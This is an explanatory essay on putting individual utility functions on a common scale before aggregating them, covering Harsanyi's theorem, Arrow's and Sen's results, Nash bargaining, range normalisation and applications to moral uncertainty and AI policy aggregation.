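# Putting utility functions on a common scale before combining them: affine and arbitrary transformations

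## Why the numbers of two utility functions cannot simply be added

A utility function represents one agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes more. Economists, decision theorists and moral philosophers often want to combine several utility functions into one ranking or one choice, which they call aggregation. They cannot simply add the numbers, because the unit and the zero of a utility function are arbitrary. Ann's 50 and Ben's 50 may stand for different things, and their sum depends on the units chosen for each function. Adding them requires a common scale, on which a difference of one unit counts the same whichever function it comes from.

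### Utility from choices between lotteries

Suppose that Ann and Ben must jointly choose one of five options: A, M, B, X or Y. A is Ann's favourite and Ben's worst. B is Ben's favourite, but Ann ranks it last, tied with X and Y. M is a compromise. These rankings don't determine how good a compromise M is. For Ann, it might be nearly as good as A or barely better than B.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to find out with lotteries, which are gambles that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Ann's worst outcome, B, is assigned 0 and her best, A, is assigned 1. She then chooses between M for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and M if p is close to 0, and somewhere in between she is indifferent. Suppose she is indifferent at p = 0.55. Her utility for M is then 0.55.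 Ben answers the same question with A and B swapped, and his utility for M is also 0.55. He is indifferent between X and an even chance of A or B, so his utility for X is 0.5, and the same is true for Y.

The method only works if preferences are orderly enough. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
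- Transitivity: if a first lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixtures of the first and third are better than the second and others are worse.

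Given these axioms, and a rule for reducing a lottery over lotteries to a simple one, the utility of a lottery equals its expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A mere ranking lacks this property. The property holds because equally good lotteries can be substituted for outcomes. To Ben, for example, M is as good as a 55% chance of B, and X is as good as a 50% chance of B, with A as the alternative in each case. A coin toss between M and X is therefore as good to him as a 52.5% chance of B, so its utility is by construction 0.525, the average of 0.55 and 0.5.

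The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. If we put Ann's best outcome at 100 instead, M moves to 55. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a general rule for finding the new number, which is to multiply the old number by the difference between the new numbers of the outcomes that were at 1 and 0, then add the new number of the outcome that was at 0. This is an affine transformation, which multiplies every number by a positive constant a and adds a constant b. Every affine transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences, because it turns an expected utility of E into aE + b, which preserves the order of expected utilities. Conversely, any two functions whose expected values represent Ann's preferences must be affine transformations of each other, because once two of her numbers are fixed, her answers about lotteries determine all the others.

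Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Changing the scale preserves the ratios between gaps, so for Ann the step from M up to A is always 9/11 of the step from B up to M. It doesn't preserve claims such as "A is worth 100 to her" or "A is twice as good as another option".

A much looser thing is an increasing transformation of arbitrary shape, or "arbitrary transformation" for short. It applies any increasing function to the numbers, straight or curved, so it keeps their order but may change the relative size of the gaps. Only the shape is arbitrary: a function that fell anywhere could reverse some of Ann's preferences. Squaring Ann's numbers, for example, turns 1, 0.55 and 0 into 1, 0.3025 and 0. The options stay in the same order, but anyone who now averages the new numbers will get her gambles wrong. A coin toss between A and B would score 0.5 and beat M, whereas Ann actually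 prefers M to the toss. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that any increasing transformation still represents the preferences, provided that it applies to the utilities of the lotteries themselves. The loss is that a lottery's number no longer equals the average of its outcomes' numbers. (Whether the lottery-based numbers measure how well Ann's life goes is a separate dispute.)

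### What happens to the sum

Suppose Ann's function runs from 0 to 100 and Ben's from 0 to 20. The ranges differ only because whoever wrote down the numbers happened to use different scales, not because of anything in Ann's or Ben's choices.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's numbers times ten | Ann, 0 to 1 | Ben, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
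| M | 55 | 11 | 66 | 165 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding a constant to all of Ben's numbers does not change the joint decision. If the constant is 1,000, all five sums rise by 1,000 and A still has the highest. Multiplying his numbers by ten gives B the highest sum instead. This moves the joint decision from Ben's worst option to his best, even though his preferences are the same and he would still make the same choice between any two lotteries.

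If both functions run from 0 to 1 and Ben's is multiplied by r before it is added to Ann's, then r is Ben's weight relative to Ann's. The sums are 1 for A, 0.55 + 0.55r for M, r for B, and 0.5r for X and Y. A has the highest sum when r is below 9/11 (about 0.82), M when r is between 9/11 and 11/9 (about 1.22), and B when r is above 11/9. The raw numbers corresponded to an r of 0.2, and multiplying Ben's by ten raised it to 2. X and Y never have the highest sum because B Pareto-dominates them, meaning that it is at least as good for both people and better for one. The example includes them because some rules for setting the scale take account of every option, including those that nobody would choose.

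Every way of adding Ann's and Ben's utilities involves choosing r or changing the shape of the functions. Shape can matter more than r. If we square both functions after putting them on the 0 to 1 scale, the compromise M scores 0.3025 + 0.3025r, which is always below the larger of 1 and r, so M cannot have the highest sum for any choice of r.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

Why add at all, though? One could multiply the numbers instead, or look only at whoever does worst. The best-known defence of adding is a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which Harsanyi (1955) published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three conditions. Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The social preferences, meaning the ranking that somebody adopts on behalf of the group, satisfy them too.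 And a Pareto condition links the two: whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, they rank equally in the social ordering. From these it follows that the social utility function W is a weighted sum of the individual functions plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

These conditions alone allow negative weights, and Harsanyi remarked in a note that ruling them out takes one more postulate. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out what different postulates imply about the weights. No weight is negative if a lottery that everyone finds at least as good must also be socially at least as good. All weights are positive if, in addition, one person's strict preference determines the social preference whenever everyone else is indifferent. The weights are also unique, up to a common factor, if for each person there is a pair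 of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Ann and Ben meet this requirement because only Ben has a preference between B and Y, and only Ann has a preference between X and a coin toss between A and B.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with hardly any mathematics. Two people each get a fruit, and both like bananas most and coconuts least. The social value is set to 1 when both get bananas and 0 when both get coconuts. The task is to find the social value when the first person gets an apple and the second gets a strawberry.

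In one coin toss, heads gives the first person the apple and the second the strawberry, and tails gives each a coconut. In another, heads gives the first person the apple and the second a coconut, and tails gives the first a coconut and the second the strawberry. Each person faces the same even chance in both tosses, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. Since two coconuts have value zero, the value of the first toss is half the value of the apple and strawberry together. The value of the second is half that of the apple with a coconut plus half that of the strawberry with a coconut. The value of the apple and strawberry together is therefore the sum of the values of each with a coconut.

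The same condition determines the weights. When the second person gets a coconut regardless, the social ranking must follow the first person's preferences. Giving the first person an apple therefore adds their utility for an apple, times a weight, to the social value. The weight is the social value of the first person getting a banana and the second a coconut.

This proof assumes that any fruit for one person can be paired with any fruit for the other. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) does not need that assumption. Suppose the social function had a component that could not be written as a combination of the individual functions and a constant. Then shifting probabilities along that component could change the social value while leaving everyone indifferent, which contradicts the Pareto condition.

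Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics of the premises who reject the independence axiom, and others who accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles. Even someone who accepts all the premises learns very little about what Ann and Ben should do, because the theorem yields a weighted sum but does not determine r.

Giving everyone a weight of one does not fill this gap, because the weights depend on the scale of each function. In the table's raw sum, Ann and Ben each have a weight of one. Rewriting both functions on the scale from 0 to 1 changes the weights to 100 and 20 but leaves the social ranking of lotteries unchanged. "Ann and Ben count equally" and "Ann counts five times as much as Ben" therefore describe the same ranking, and neither phrase means anything until somebody fixes the scale of each function. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, since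 the unit is arbitrary, one can always choose individual scales with the weights built in, which turns any weighted sum into a plain one. Requiring equal weights therefore does not, by itself, rule out any positive value of r.

Karni and Weymark describe the ratio of two people's weights as a rate of conversion between one person's utility differences and the other's. They add that the rate depends on which versions of the utility functions are chosen, and that this choice needs its own justification. A mediator who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions and chooses M has in effect set r somewhere from 9/11 to 11/9, perhaps without thinking about it. An onlooker can infer from the choice of M which r the mediator used, but not whether that r was right.

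### Moral theories, AI systems and measures of disagreement

Hänni lists cases in which somebody decides on behalf of several parties with their own preferences, such as a family deciding for its members, the European Union for its member states, a person for their future selves, or an AI agent for the humans it acts for. The list also includes a single person who is unsure which moral theory is correct and may want to combine the theories' verdicts, weighting each theory by the credence (subjective probability) it deserves. Hänni cautions, and this seems right, that some theories, such as deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results), may not supply suitable preferences over lotteries.

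Even when moral theories assign numerical utilities, adding the numbers can give one theory too much weight because of its scale. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives the example of an agent who divides its credence between average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average utility, and total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. The agent can create either one person or a thousand in an otherwise empty universe. With a thousand people, the total is a thousand times the average, so if the agent multiplies each theory's numbers by its credence in that theory and adds the results, total utilitarianism determines the choice even when the agent thinks it very unlikely to be correct.

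Armstrong then adds a third option, ten thousand people, and a third theory, "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Two to the power of ten thousand has more than three thousand digits, so almost any credence in this bizarre theory, however small, is enough for it to outweigh the other two.

Dividing all of total utilitarianism's utilities by a thousand leaves its ranking of every lottery unchanged. The stakes may be higher when more people exist, as a total utilitarian might reply, but the size of the utilities can't establish this. Credence measures how likely a theory is to be true, not the size of its units. The relative weight r of two theories is the ratio of their credences multiplied by the ratio of their scales, and the agent has only the ratio of credences.

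An AI system that serves many people needs the second ratio as well. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to such a system. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The argument first has to fix one utility function for each person, out of all those that describe the same preferences, because otherwise the sum would have no definite meaning.

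Utility functions cannot simply be subtracted either. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study humans who delegate decisions to AI agents, and want to measure how far an agent's preferences differ from those of its human. Suppose that Ann's values are 100, 55, 0, 0 and 0, and her assistant's are 207, 117, 7, 7 and 7. The assistant's numbers are hers doubled with seven added, so their preferences are identical even though every number differs. These differences come from both the unit and the zero of the scale.

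Sourbut and colleagues therefore start with a normalisation, a rule that picks one representative from all the equivalent versions of a utility function. Their rule subtracts a shift from each function and divides the result by a factor, both chosen so that two normalised functions are equal exactly when they represent the same preferences. They then measure the distance between the normalised functions. Many shifts and factors would meet that requirement, and the choice among them affects which disagreements count most in the measured distance.

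## The case for rules that need no common scale

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation can establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Kenneth Arrow took the same view, and in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) he tried to derive collective decisions from individual rankings alone.

The case for rules that need no common scale is strong. Suppose one economist believes that Ben's preferences are as strong as Ann's and another believes that they are ten times as strong. Both will predict the same choices from Ann and Ben in every situation, including choices between lotteries, so no choice can show which economist is right. If the joint decision is supposed to depend on what Ann and Ben prefer, it shouldn't depend on which economist is right. Yet multiplying Ben's numbers by ten changed the option with the highest raw sum from A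 to B. Whoever writes down the numbers can therefore decide the outcome by choosing their scale, even while claiming only to have added them up.

The same problem arises when software infers what people want. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that one can infer a reward function (a numerical score for each action in each situation) from a person's behaviour, but that every affine transformation of that function explains the behaviour equally well. The problem also arises in game theory, where the "price of anarchy" compares the total payoff that self-interested players reach with the best total available. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows that an affine change to one player's payoffs can change this measure without changing the game's strategic structure.

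On this view, a sound rule must give the same answer however each function is rescaled.

### Which rewritings should make no difference

Economists make this precise with an invariance condition, which specifies the transformations of the utility functions that must leave the collective ranking unchanged. The more transformations it includes, the less information a rule can use. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) sets out the main conditions. Below, uᵢ is person i's utility function, vᵢ is the transformed version, each φ is an increasing function, and each a is positive.

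| Permitted rewriting | Formula | Comparisons between people that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Separate increasing transformations | vᵢ = φᵢ(uᵢ) | None |
| Separate affine transformations | vᵢ = aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | None |
| Common unit | vᵢ = auᵢ + bᵢ | Gains and losses |
| Common unit and zero | vᵢ = auᵢ + b | Gains, losses and levels |
| One shared increasing transformation | vᵢ = φ(uᵢ) | Levels |

With a common unit, it makes sense to say that Ann gains more from a move from B to M than Ben loses. With comparable levels, it makes sense to say that Ben is better off under M than Ann is under B. If each person's utility function can undergo its own affine transformation, neither claim makes sense, because only the ratios between one person's own utility gaps are preserved.

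d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a common zero makes no difference without a common unit. This is because we can add 1 to both Ann's and Ben's functions, double Ben's, subtract 1 from both, and then halve Ben's. Each step is allowed because it either shifts both functions equally or rescales one of them. Together they leave Ann's function unchanged but raise Ben's by 0.5, so the zeros no longer match. A zero is useful only if it is tied to a particular outcome.

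*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) applies similar conditions to engineering, where the designer of a system with many controllers must decide how to combine their costs into one.

### From separate scales to a dictator

Arrow asked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one and meets four conditions, which Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, states as follows:

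- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Independence: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preference prevails whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. For example, majority voting fails the first condition because majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

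Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that utilities based on lotteries don't offer a way out, even though they contain more than a ranking. Locating M between B and A takes three options, but when a rule ranks A against M, independence lets it use only the numbers for A and M. For Ann those are 1 and 0.55. Multiplying her function by 2.2 and subtracting 1.2 changes them to 1 and 0.01. If the rule must treat the two versions alike, it can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, so it can use only the order. D'Aspremont and Gevers state as a theorem that, given independence, the first two rows of the table are equivalent.

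With two people, a short further argument shows that one of them must be a dictator, who gets their way in every conflict. d'Aspremont and Gevers use a stronger Pareto condition, under which any option that Pareto-dominates another ranks higher. They show that this condition and independence together make the options' labels irrelevant. A rule that ranks Ann's preferred option higher in one conflict with Ben must therefore do so in all of them, and likewise for Ben. The only alternative is for every conflict to be a tie. But Ann and Ben disagree about A and B, and also about A and X. If both conflicts are ties, B and X must rank equally, which violates the Pareto condition because B is better than X for Ben and no worse for Ann.

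Another rule puts each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, then adds the results. Shifting or rescaling Ben's function beforehand doesn't change the outcome, so the rule passes the test of separate affine transformations. It avoids dictatorship by giving up independence. M's place on Ben's new scale depends on A and B, so how much he likes B affects how the group ranks A against M. The same is true of other normalisations that set each person's scale from the available options.

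The argument from arbitrary units therefore defeats the raw sum but not the normalised one. Rejecting the normalised sum as well requires independence as a further premise, and that premise seems less secure. Combined with separate scales, it discards the gap ratios, which Ann's choices between lotteries do reveal.

### What comparisons between people would permit

A rule can keep independence if it can compare different people's utilities. Nebel (2024) notes that such comparisons provide enough information to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions together.

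The form of the rule depends on which comparisons are allowed. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, given a common unit, the plain utilitarian sum is the only rule that satisfies independence, the strong Pareto condition and anonymity. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who has which utility. Roberts reports that without anonymity the possible rules are weighted sums, so Ben's relative weight r again has to be chosen.

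If levels are comparable but gains are not, the results are more extreme. Besides the three conditions just listed, d'Aspremont and Gevers assume that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence. It follows that when two people disagree about two options, nobody else is affected, and one of the two is worse off than the other under both, either the worse-off person wins every such conflict or the better-off person does, regardless of how much each stands to gain. Ruling out rules that systematically favour the best-off leaves leximin, which ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person and breaks ties by the utility of the next worst off.

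Adding 1,000 to all of Ben's raw numbers leaves A with the highest sum but changes leximin's choice. Before the change, leximin picks M because it is the only option that leaves neither person at zero. Afterwards, Ben's number is higher than Ann's under every option, so leximin compares the options by Ann's number first and picks A.

A common unit and zero allow both of these rules and some others, but Roberts points out that even this leaves a rule little room to care more about inequality as it grows. If utilities of 10 and 10 are collectively as good as 8 and 14, then rescaling the differences from 10 shows that 10 and 10 must also be as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. The rule therefore can't treat the mild inequality of 9 and 12 as acceptable and the severe inequality of 6 and 18 as a serious loss.

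These theorems only show what follows for someone who already has the comparisons. A sceptic can accept every proof and still object that utilitarians assume a common unit, that defenders of leximin assume comparable levels, and that neither assumption comes from anybody's preferences.

### Multiplying gains instead of adding utilities

John Nash found a rule in 1950 that works with separate affine scales and still treats people alike. He was studying bargaining, in which there is a default outcome: what happens if the parties reach no agreement. The Nash solution is the option or lottery that maximises the product of the gains over the default, among those that leave nobody below it:

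(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are Ann's and Ben's utilities for the default. Adding a constant to Ann's function raises both u₁ and d₁, so the constant cancels inside the bracket. Multiplying her function by a₁ and Ben's by a₂ multiplies every product by a₁a₂, so the same option still has the highest product.

Suppose failing to agree would be as bad for Ann and Ben as their worst options, so the default is (0, 0). M then scores 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The other four options each leave somebody with no gain and score 0. A coin toss between A and B scores 0.25, and no other lottery beats M. On the raw scales, M scores 55 × 11 = 605. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten raises that to 6,050, but M still has the highest score.

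Nash derived the product from four axioms:

- Affine transformations of either person's function, applied to the default as well, don't change the solution.
- The solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that nothing else available Pareto-dominates it.
- If the problem is symmetric between the two people, they receive equal gains.
- Removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change the solution, provided that the default stays the same.

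The proof starts by rescaling both functions so that the default is at (0, 0) and the point with the highest product is at (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a point with (1, 1) would give a higher product. If every point with a sum of at most 2 were available, the set would be symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). Removing the points that aren't actually available can't change this, by the last axiom. The answer also holds on the original scales, by the first axiom.

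Nash's last axiom and Arrow's independence condition are different requirements, though both are often called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Nash's axiom requires that removing unchosen options not change the choice. Arrow's condition would forbid a rule from using utilities for the default when it ranks A against M. Nash's rule avoids Sen's result by using each person's utility for the default as well as for A and M.

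Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution that replaces Nash's last axiom with a monotonicity condition. Their solution is the Pareto-optimal point at which both people receive the same fraction of the largest gain each could have without pushing the other below the default. The multipliers cancel here too, because each gain is divided by another gain on the same scale. The monotonicity condition says that if new possibilities raise the most Ben can get at every level of Ann's utility, and her own best possible result stays the same, Ben doesn't end up worse off. Nash's solution can violate this condition. With the default at (0, 0), both rules pick M.

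### Does the default outcome replace the scale?

Suppose now that failing to agree means X, so that Ben starts from 0.5 instead of 0. M would give Ann a gain of 0.55 and Ben only 0.05. Consider a lottery that yields M with probability q and B otherwise. Ann's gain is 0.55q and Ben's is 0.5 − 0.45q, and the product is highest at q = 5/9. Nash's rule therefore selects a lottery of 5/9 M and 4/9 B, which gives Ann about 0.31 and Ben 0.75. (Kalai and Smorodinsky's lottery is almost the same, with a 54.6% chance of M.)

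Ben does much better, although nobody's preferences have changed. The arithmetic supports the objection that the default now determines their relative weights, as a common scale would. A Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum in which each person's weight is one divided by their gain. Ben's relative weight r is therefore Ann's gain divided by his, which is 1 when the default is (0, 0) and 11/9 when it is X.

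When r is 11/9, M and B have equal weighted sums, and so does every lottery between them. Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions then has no reason to prefer one of these lotteries to another, or to rank a lottery above both of its possible results. Nash's rule does rank a lottery above both results, so it doesn't rank lotteries by their expected social value. Its defenders can reply that it divides the gains more fairly than either M or B would. That is a real advantage, but they must reject one of Harsanyi's premises to get it.

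The objection also has a good answer, because what happens if talks fail can often be observed, while the unit of Ben's utility can't. Two business partners may know from their contract what each would keep if they split up, and Nash's rule can then use that fact instead of a comparison of their utility units.

A default can be factual but unfair. Suppose Ben can threaten Ann with something as far below her worst option as A is above it, at no loss to himself, so that the default is (−1, 0). Nash's rule then gives B a probability of about 80% and M only 20%, without Ben having to carry out the threat. This may correctly describe what hard bargainers would agree to, but defending it as a moral judgement requires a reason why Ben's power to threaten should count, and finding one looks no easier than justifying a value of r. D'Aspremont and Gevers limit their study to social welfare judgements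 and set committee decisions aside. Some problems also have no default to observe. For example, when one person gives weight to two conflicting moral theories, no contract specifies what each theory gets if there is no agreement.

### Ranking AI policies by how many others they beat

Voting rules need neither a unit nor a default. Under the Borda count, for example, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Alamdari and colleagues adapt such rules to reinforcement learning, where a policy specifies how a system acts in each state of its environment. Several people share the environment but have different reward functions, and the task is to find one policy for all of them. Listing and ranking every policy is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

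Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy by how often it leads to each action in each state. The possible combinations of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each point in it represents a policy. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that are no better for that person. A rank of 0.9 means the policy is at least as good for that person as 90% of the alternatives. Rescaling the rewards does not change this rank.

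Ann and Ben's problem is a simple case with one state and five actions, so a policy is a lottery over the five options. About 9% of these lotteries are better than M for Ann and about 36% are better for Ben, so M has a rank of 0.91 for her and 0.64 for him. Ben's rank is lower because many of the lotteries give weight to X and Y, which he likes almost as much as M. The "max-quantile" rule in *Policy Aggregation* maximizes the lowest rank. Here it selects a lottery of roughly 84% M and 16% B, which has a rank of 0.82 for both. If we delete X and Y, the rule picks M for certain.

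So this method is also a normalisation. It applies an increasing, non-affine function to each person's expected rewards, and the set of available policies determines the shape of that function. Like the normalised sum, it violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The main theorem in *Policy Aggregation* is that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree. The policy at the polytope's centre of gravity achieves this, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. No higher guarantee holds in general. If there are as many actions as people and each person wants only their own action, somebody gets at most an equal share. The central policy does not depend on what anyone wants, so Alamdari and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that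 searches for the highest rank everyone can have at once. Some other voting rules are much harder to compute. For instance, finding the policy that is optimal for the most people is NP-hard even to approximate, although integer programming solved the cases they tried.

They tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses, each of which may drift from normal to risky to an incident. The system can inspect at most one warehouse at a time, and people differ in which warehouses they care about and how large their penalties are. The table shows averages over ten random instances. A Gini index of 0 means everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's results, so higher is better.

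| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off first | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Adding the rewards gave one person almost no weight. This is good evidence against adding rewards on arbitrary scales, because the experimenters had multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, which affected how much those penalties counted in the sum. It is weaker evidence against adding as such, because the sum and the worst-off rule appear to have used the raw rewards, so a sum of normalised rewards was not tested. To measure equality at all, Alamdari and colleagues first put everyone's results on a scale from 0 to 1, so their scoring used the kind of common scale that their rules avoid.

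*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach from policies to text. The aim is to find a statement that a divided group can accept among the endless statements a language model could write. The paper uses the proportional veto core, a condition also applied in *Policy Aggregation*. Under it, 30% of the group can block a statement if there is a set containing more than 70% of the alternatives that they all prefer to it. The paper's algorithm samples statements from the model, then repeatedly picks a random person and deletes that person's least favourite remaining statement until only one is left. The number of samples needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of the group. In tests on simulated preferences, the algorithm reliably found statements that came close to satisfying the condition, while standard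 voting rules such as plurality sometimes chose statements far from satisfying it.

The percentages depend on how likely the model is to produce each statement. If it writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time, even a small minority can block the insult. A model that mostly wrote insults would give that minority much less protection. Chooi and colleagues call the model's distribution over statements a "yardstick" for how much influence each group deserves, and they acknowledge that voters must broadly accept it. Nash's rule has the same difficulty with the default, because people can avoid comparing utilities only if they agree on something else to measure from.

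In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) apply Nash's product to a similar task. They represent each person by a language model, treat the probability it assigns to a statement as that person's utility, and choose a lottery over statements that maximises the product of expected utilities. Multiplying one person's probabilities by a constant would not change the choice. Under the chosen lottery, no group can use its proportional share of the probability to make one member better off without making another worse off, and small simulations confirmed this. Maximising the sum of utilities failed the same test. To choose a single statement, however, they maximise the lowest log-probability that any person's model assigns to it, which requires utility levels to be comparable between people. Someone whose model spreads its probability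 thinly over many statements will tend to look badly off whatever the group chooses, and so will have more influence on the result.

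## The case for giving every function the same range

Range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule, removes the arbitrary unit and zero but still adds utilities. It replaces a utility function u with

û(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u)

where min u and max u are the function's lowest and highest values over the options. Each function then runs from 0 to 1, and the a and b of any earlier affine transformation cancel. (The formula fails for someone who is indifferent between all the options, but that person's numbers couldn't affect the ranking anyway.)

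Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these normalised functions. For Ann and Ben, M scores 1.10, A and B score 1 each, and X and Y score 0.5 each, so they choose M. The rule fixes Ben's relative weight r at 1.

Supporters often compare the rule to voting. Each person adds between 0 and 1 to an option's score, so nobody can dominate the decision just by having larger numbers. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would determine the result of any plain sum. Even someone who believes that such a person exists might think it unfair to let them decide everything.

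*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens with a passage that gives another argument: we can only tell whether one person's preference is stronger than another's by looking at how both people compare the two options with further alternatives. Ann's 0.55 for M, for example, came from comparing M with A and B. Everyone with any preferences has a best and a worst option, so these are natural alternatives to use. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that no other basis for comparing people could work if utility represents only strength of preference.

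### Measuring preferences in probabilities

Karni and Weymark turn this idea into a proof. They measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another by the difference between the lotteries' utilities on the scale from 0 to 1, which is a difference in the probability of the person's best outcome. Ann's preference for M over B has strength 0.55, because moving from B to M is worth as much to her as raising her chance of A from 0 to 55%. Ben's preference for B over M has strength 0.45. Strength also measures how much probability of their best outcome a person would give up to get the lottery they prefer.

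Karni and Weymark then add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's conditions. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength over a pair of lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the two lotteries must rank equally in the social ordering. For example, if Ann prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A, both with strength 1, then A and B must tie. By Harsanyi's theorem, the social value is a weighted sum of the two normalised functions, so A scores Ann's weight and B scores Ben's. A and B therefore tie only if the weights are equal.

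In a larger group, other people may also care about A and B, so the proof needs a conflict that involves only two people. Under the condition that makes Harsanyi's weights unique, there is a pair of lotteries that only Ann cares about and another that only Ben cares about. If Ann's preference is stronger, it can be weakened to match Ben's by mixing some of her worse lottery into her better one. Two coin tosses then put Ann and Ben in conflict. In the first, heads gives Ann's better lottery and tails gives Ben's worse. In the second, heads gives Ann's worse lottery and tails gives Ben's better. Ann prefers the first toss exactly as strongly as Ben prefers the second, and everyone else is indifferent. The axiom requires the two tosses to be ranked equally, so Ann and Ben must have equal weights. The same argument works for any two people.

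Economists usually derive equal weights by requiring that the social ranking stay the same if people swap preferences, which involves comparing imaginary societies. Karni and Weymark's proof uses only the preferences that people actually have. It shows that no comparison of this kind is needed, contrary to what Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont claimed in 1998.

The controversial step, which comes before the proof, is to treat a strength of 0.5 for Ann as equal to a strength of 0.5 for Ben. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgement. They treat people as if everyone had the same capacity for well-being, even if that is false. They cite Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this assumption rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

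They also ask why we shouldn't use, say, the square root of the probability difference for one person and its cube for another. They offer three answers:

- Probability differences are a natural measure of strength.
- They make the utility of a lottery easy to compute.
- If two people have equally strong opposing claims, the claims remain equal when both lotteries are diluted in the same way.

Karni and Weymark admit that all three answers are contentious. Even if accepted, they only support a straight-line measure over a curved one. If we doubled all of Ben's strengths, the measure would still be based on probability differences and just as easy to compute, and equal claims would still be equal after dilution. The case for equal ranges therefore depends entirely on the ethical principle.

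That principle also seems too weak to justify the rule. If Ann and Ben have equal capacities for well-being, their functions should perhaps have the same range over all the lives they could lead, but it doesn't follow that they have the same range over five particular options. The gap between A and B might be the difference between two films for Ann and between health and chronic pain for Ben, yet range normalisation gives both gaps a value of 1.

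### Other axioms that lead to the same rule

Dhillon and Mertens start from Arrow's theorem instead of Harsanyi's. They weaken Arrow's axioms, using only preferences over lotteries as input, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened set. Their main change is to let the collective ranking depend on how strong preferences are. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, shows why this is attractive with an example much like Ann and Ben's. Two people each rank the other's favourite last, and both give a third option a utility of α. It seems reasonable to rank the third option last when α is near 0 and first when it is near 1, but Arrow's independence condition rules this out. Under relative utilitarianism, the switch happens at 0.5, so M, at 0.55, only just comes first.

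In place of Arrow's condition, Dhillon and Mertens use "independence of redundant alternatives". An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the other options that everyone finds equally good. The condition requires that people's views about redundant options not affect how the other options rank. This helps explain why the axioms single out the range, because a redundant option always lies between each person's best and worst among the other options. It can't change anyone's range, but it can change an average, a total or a measure of spread.

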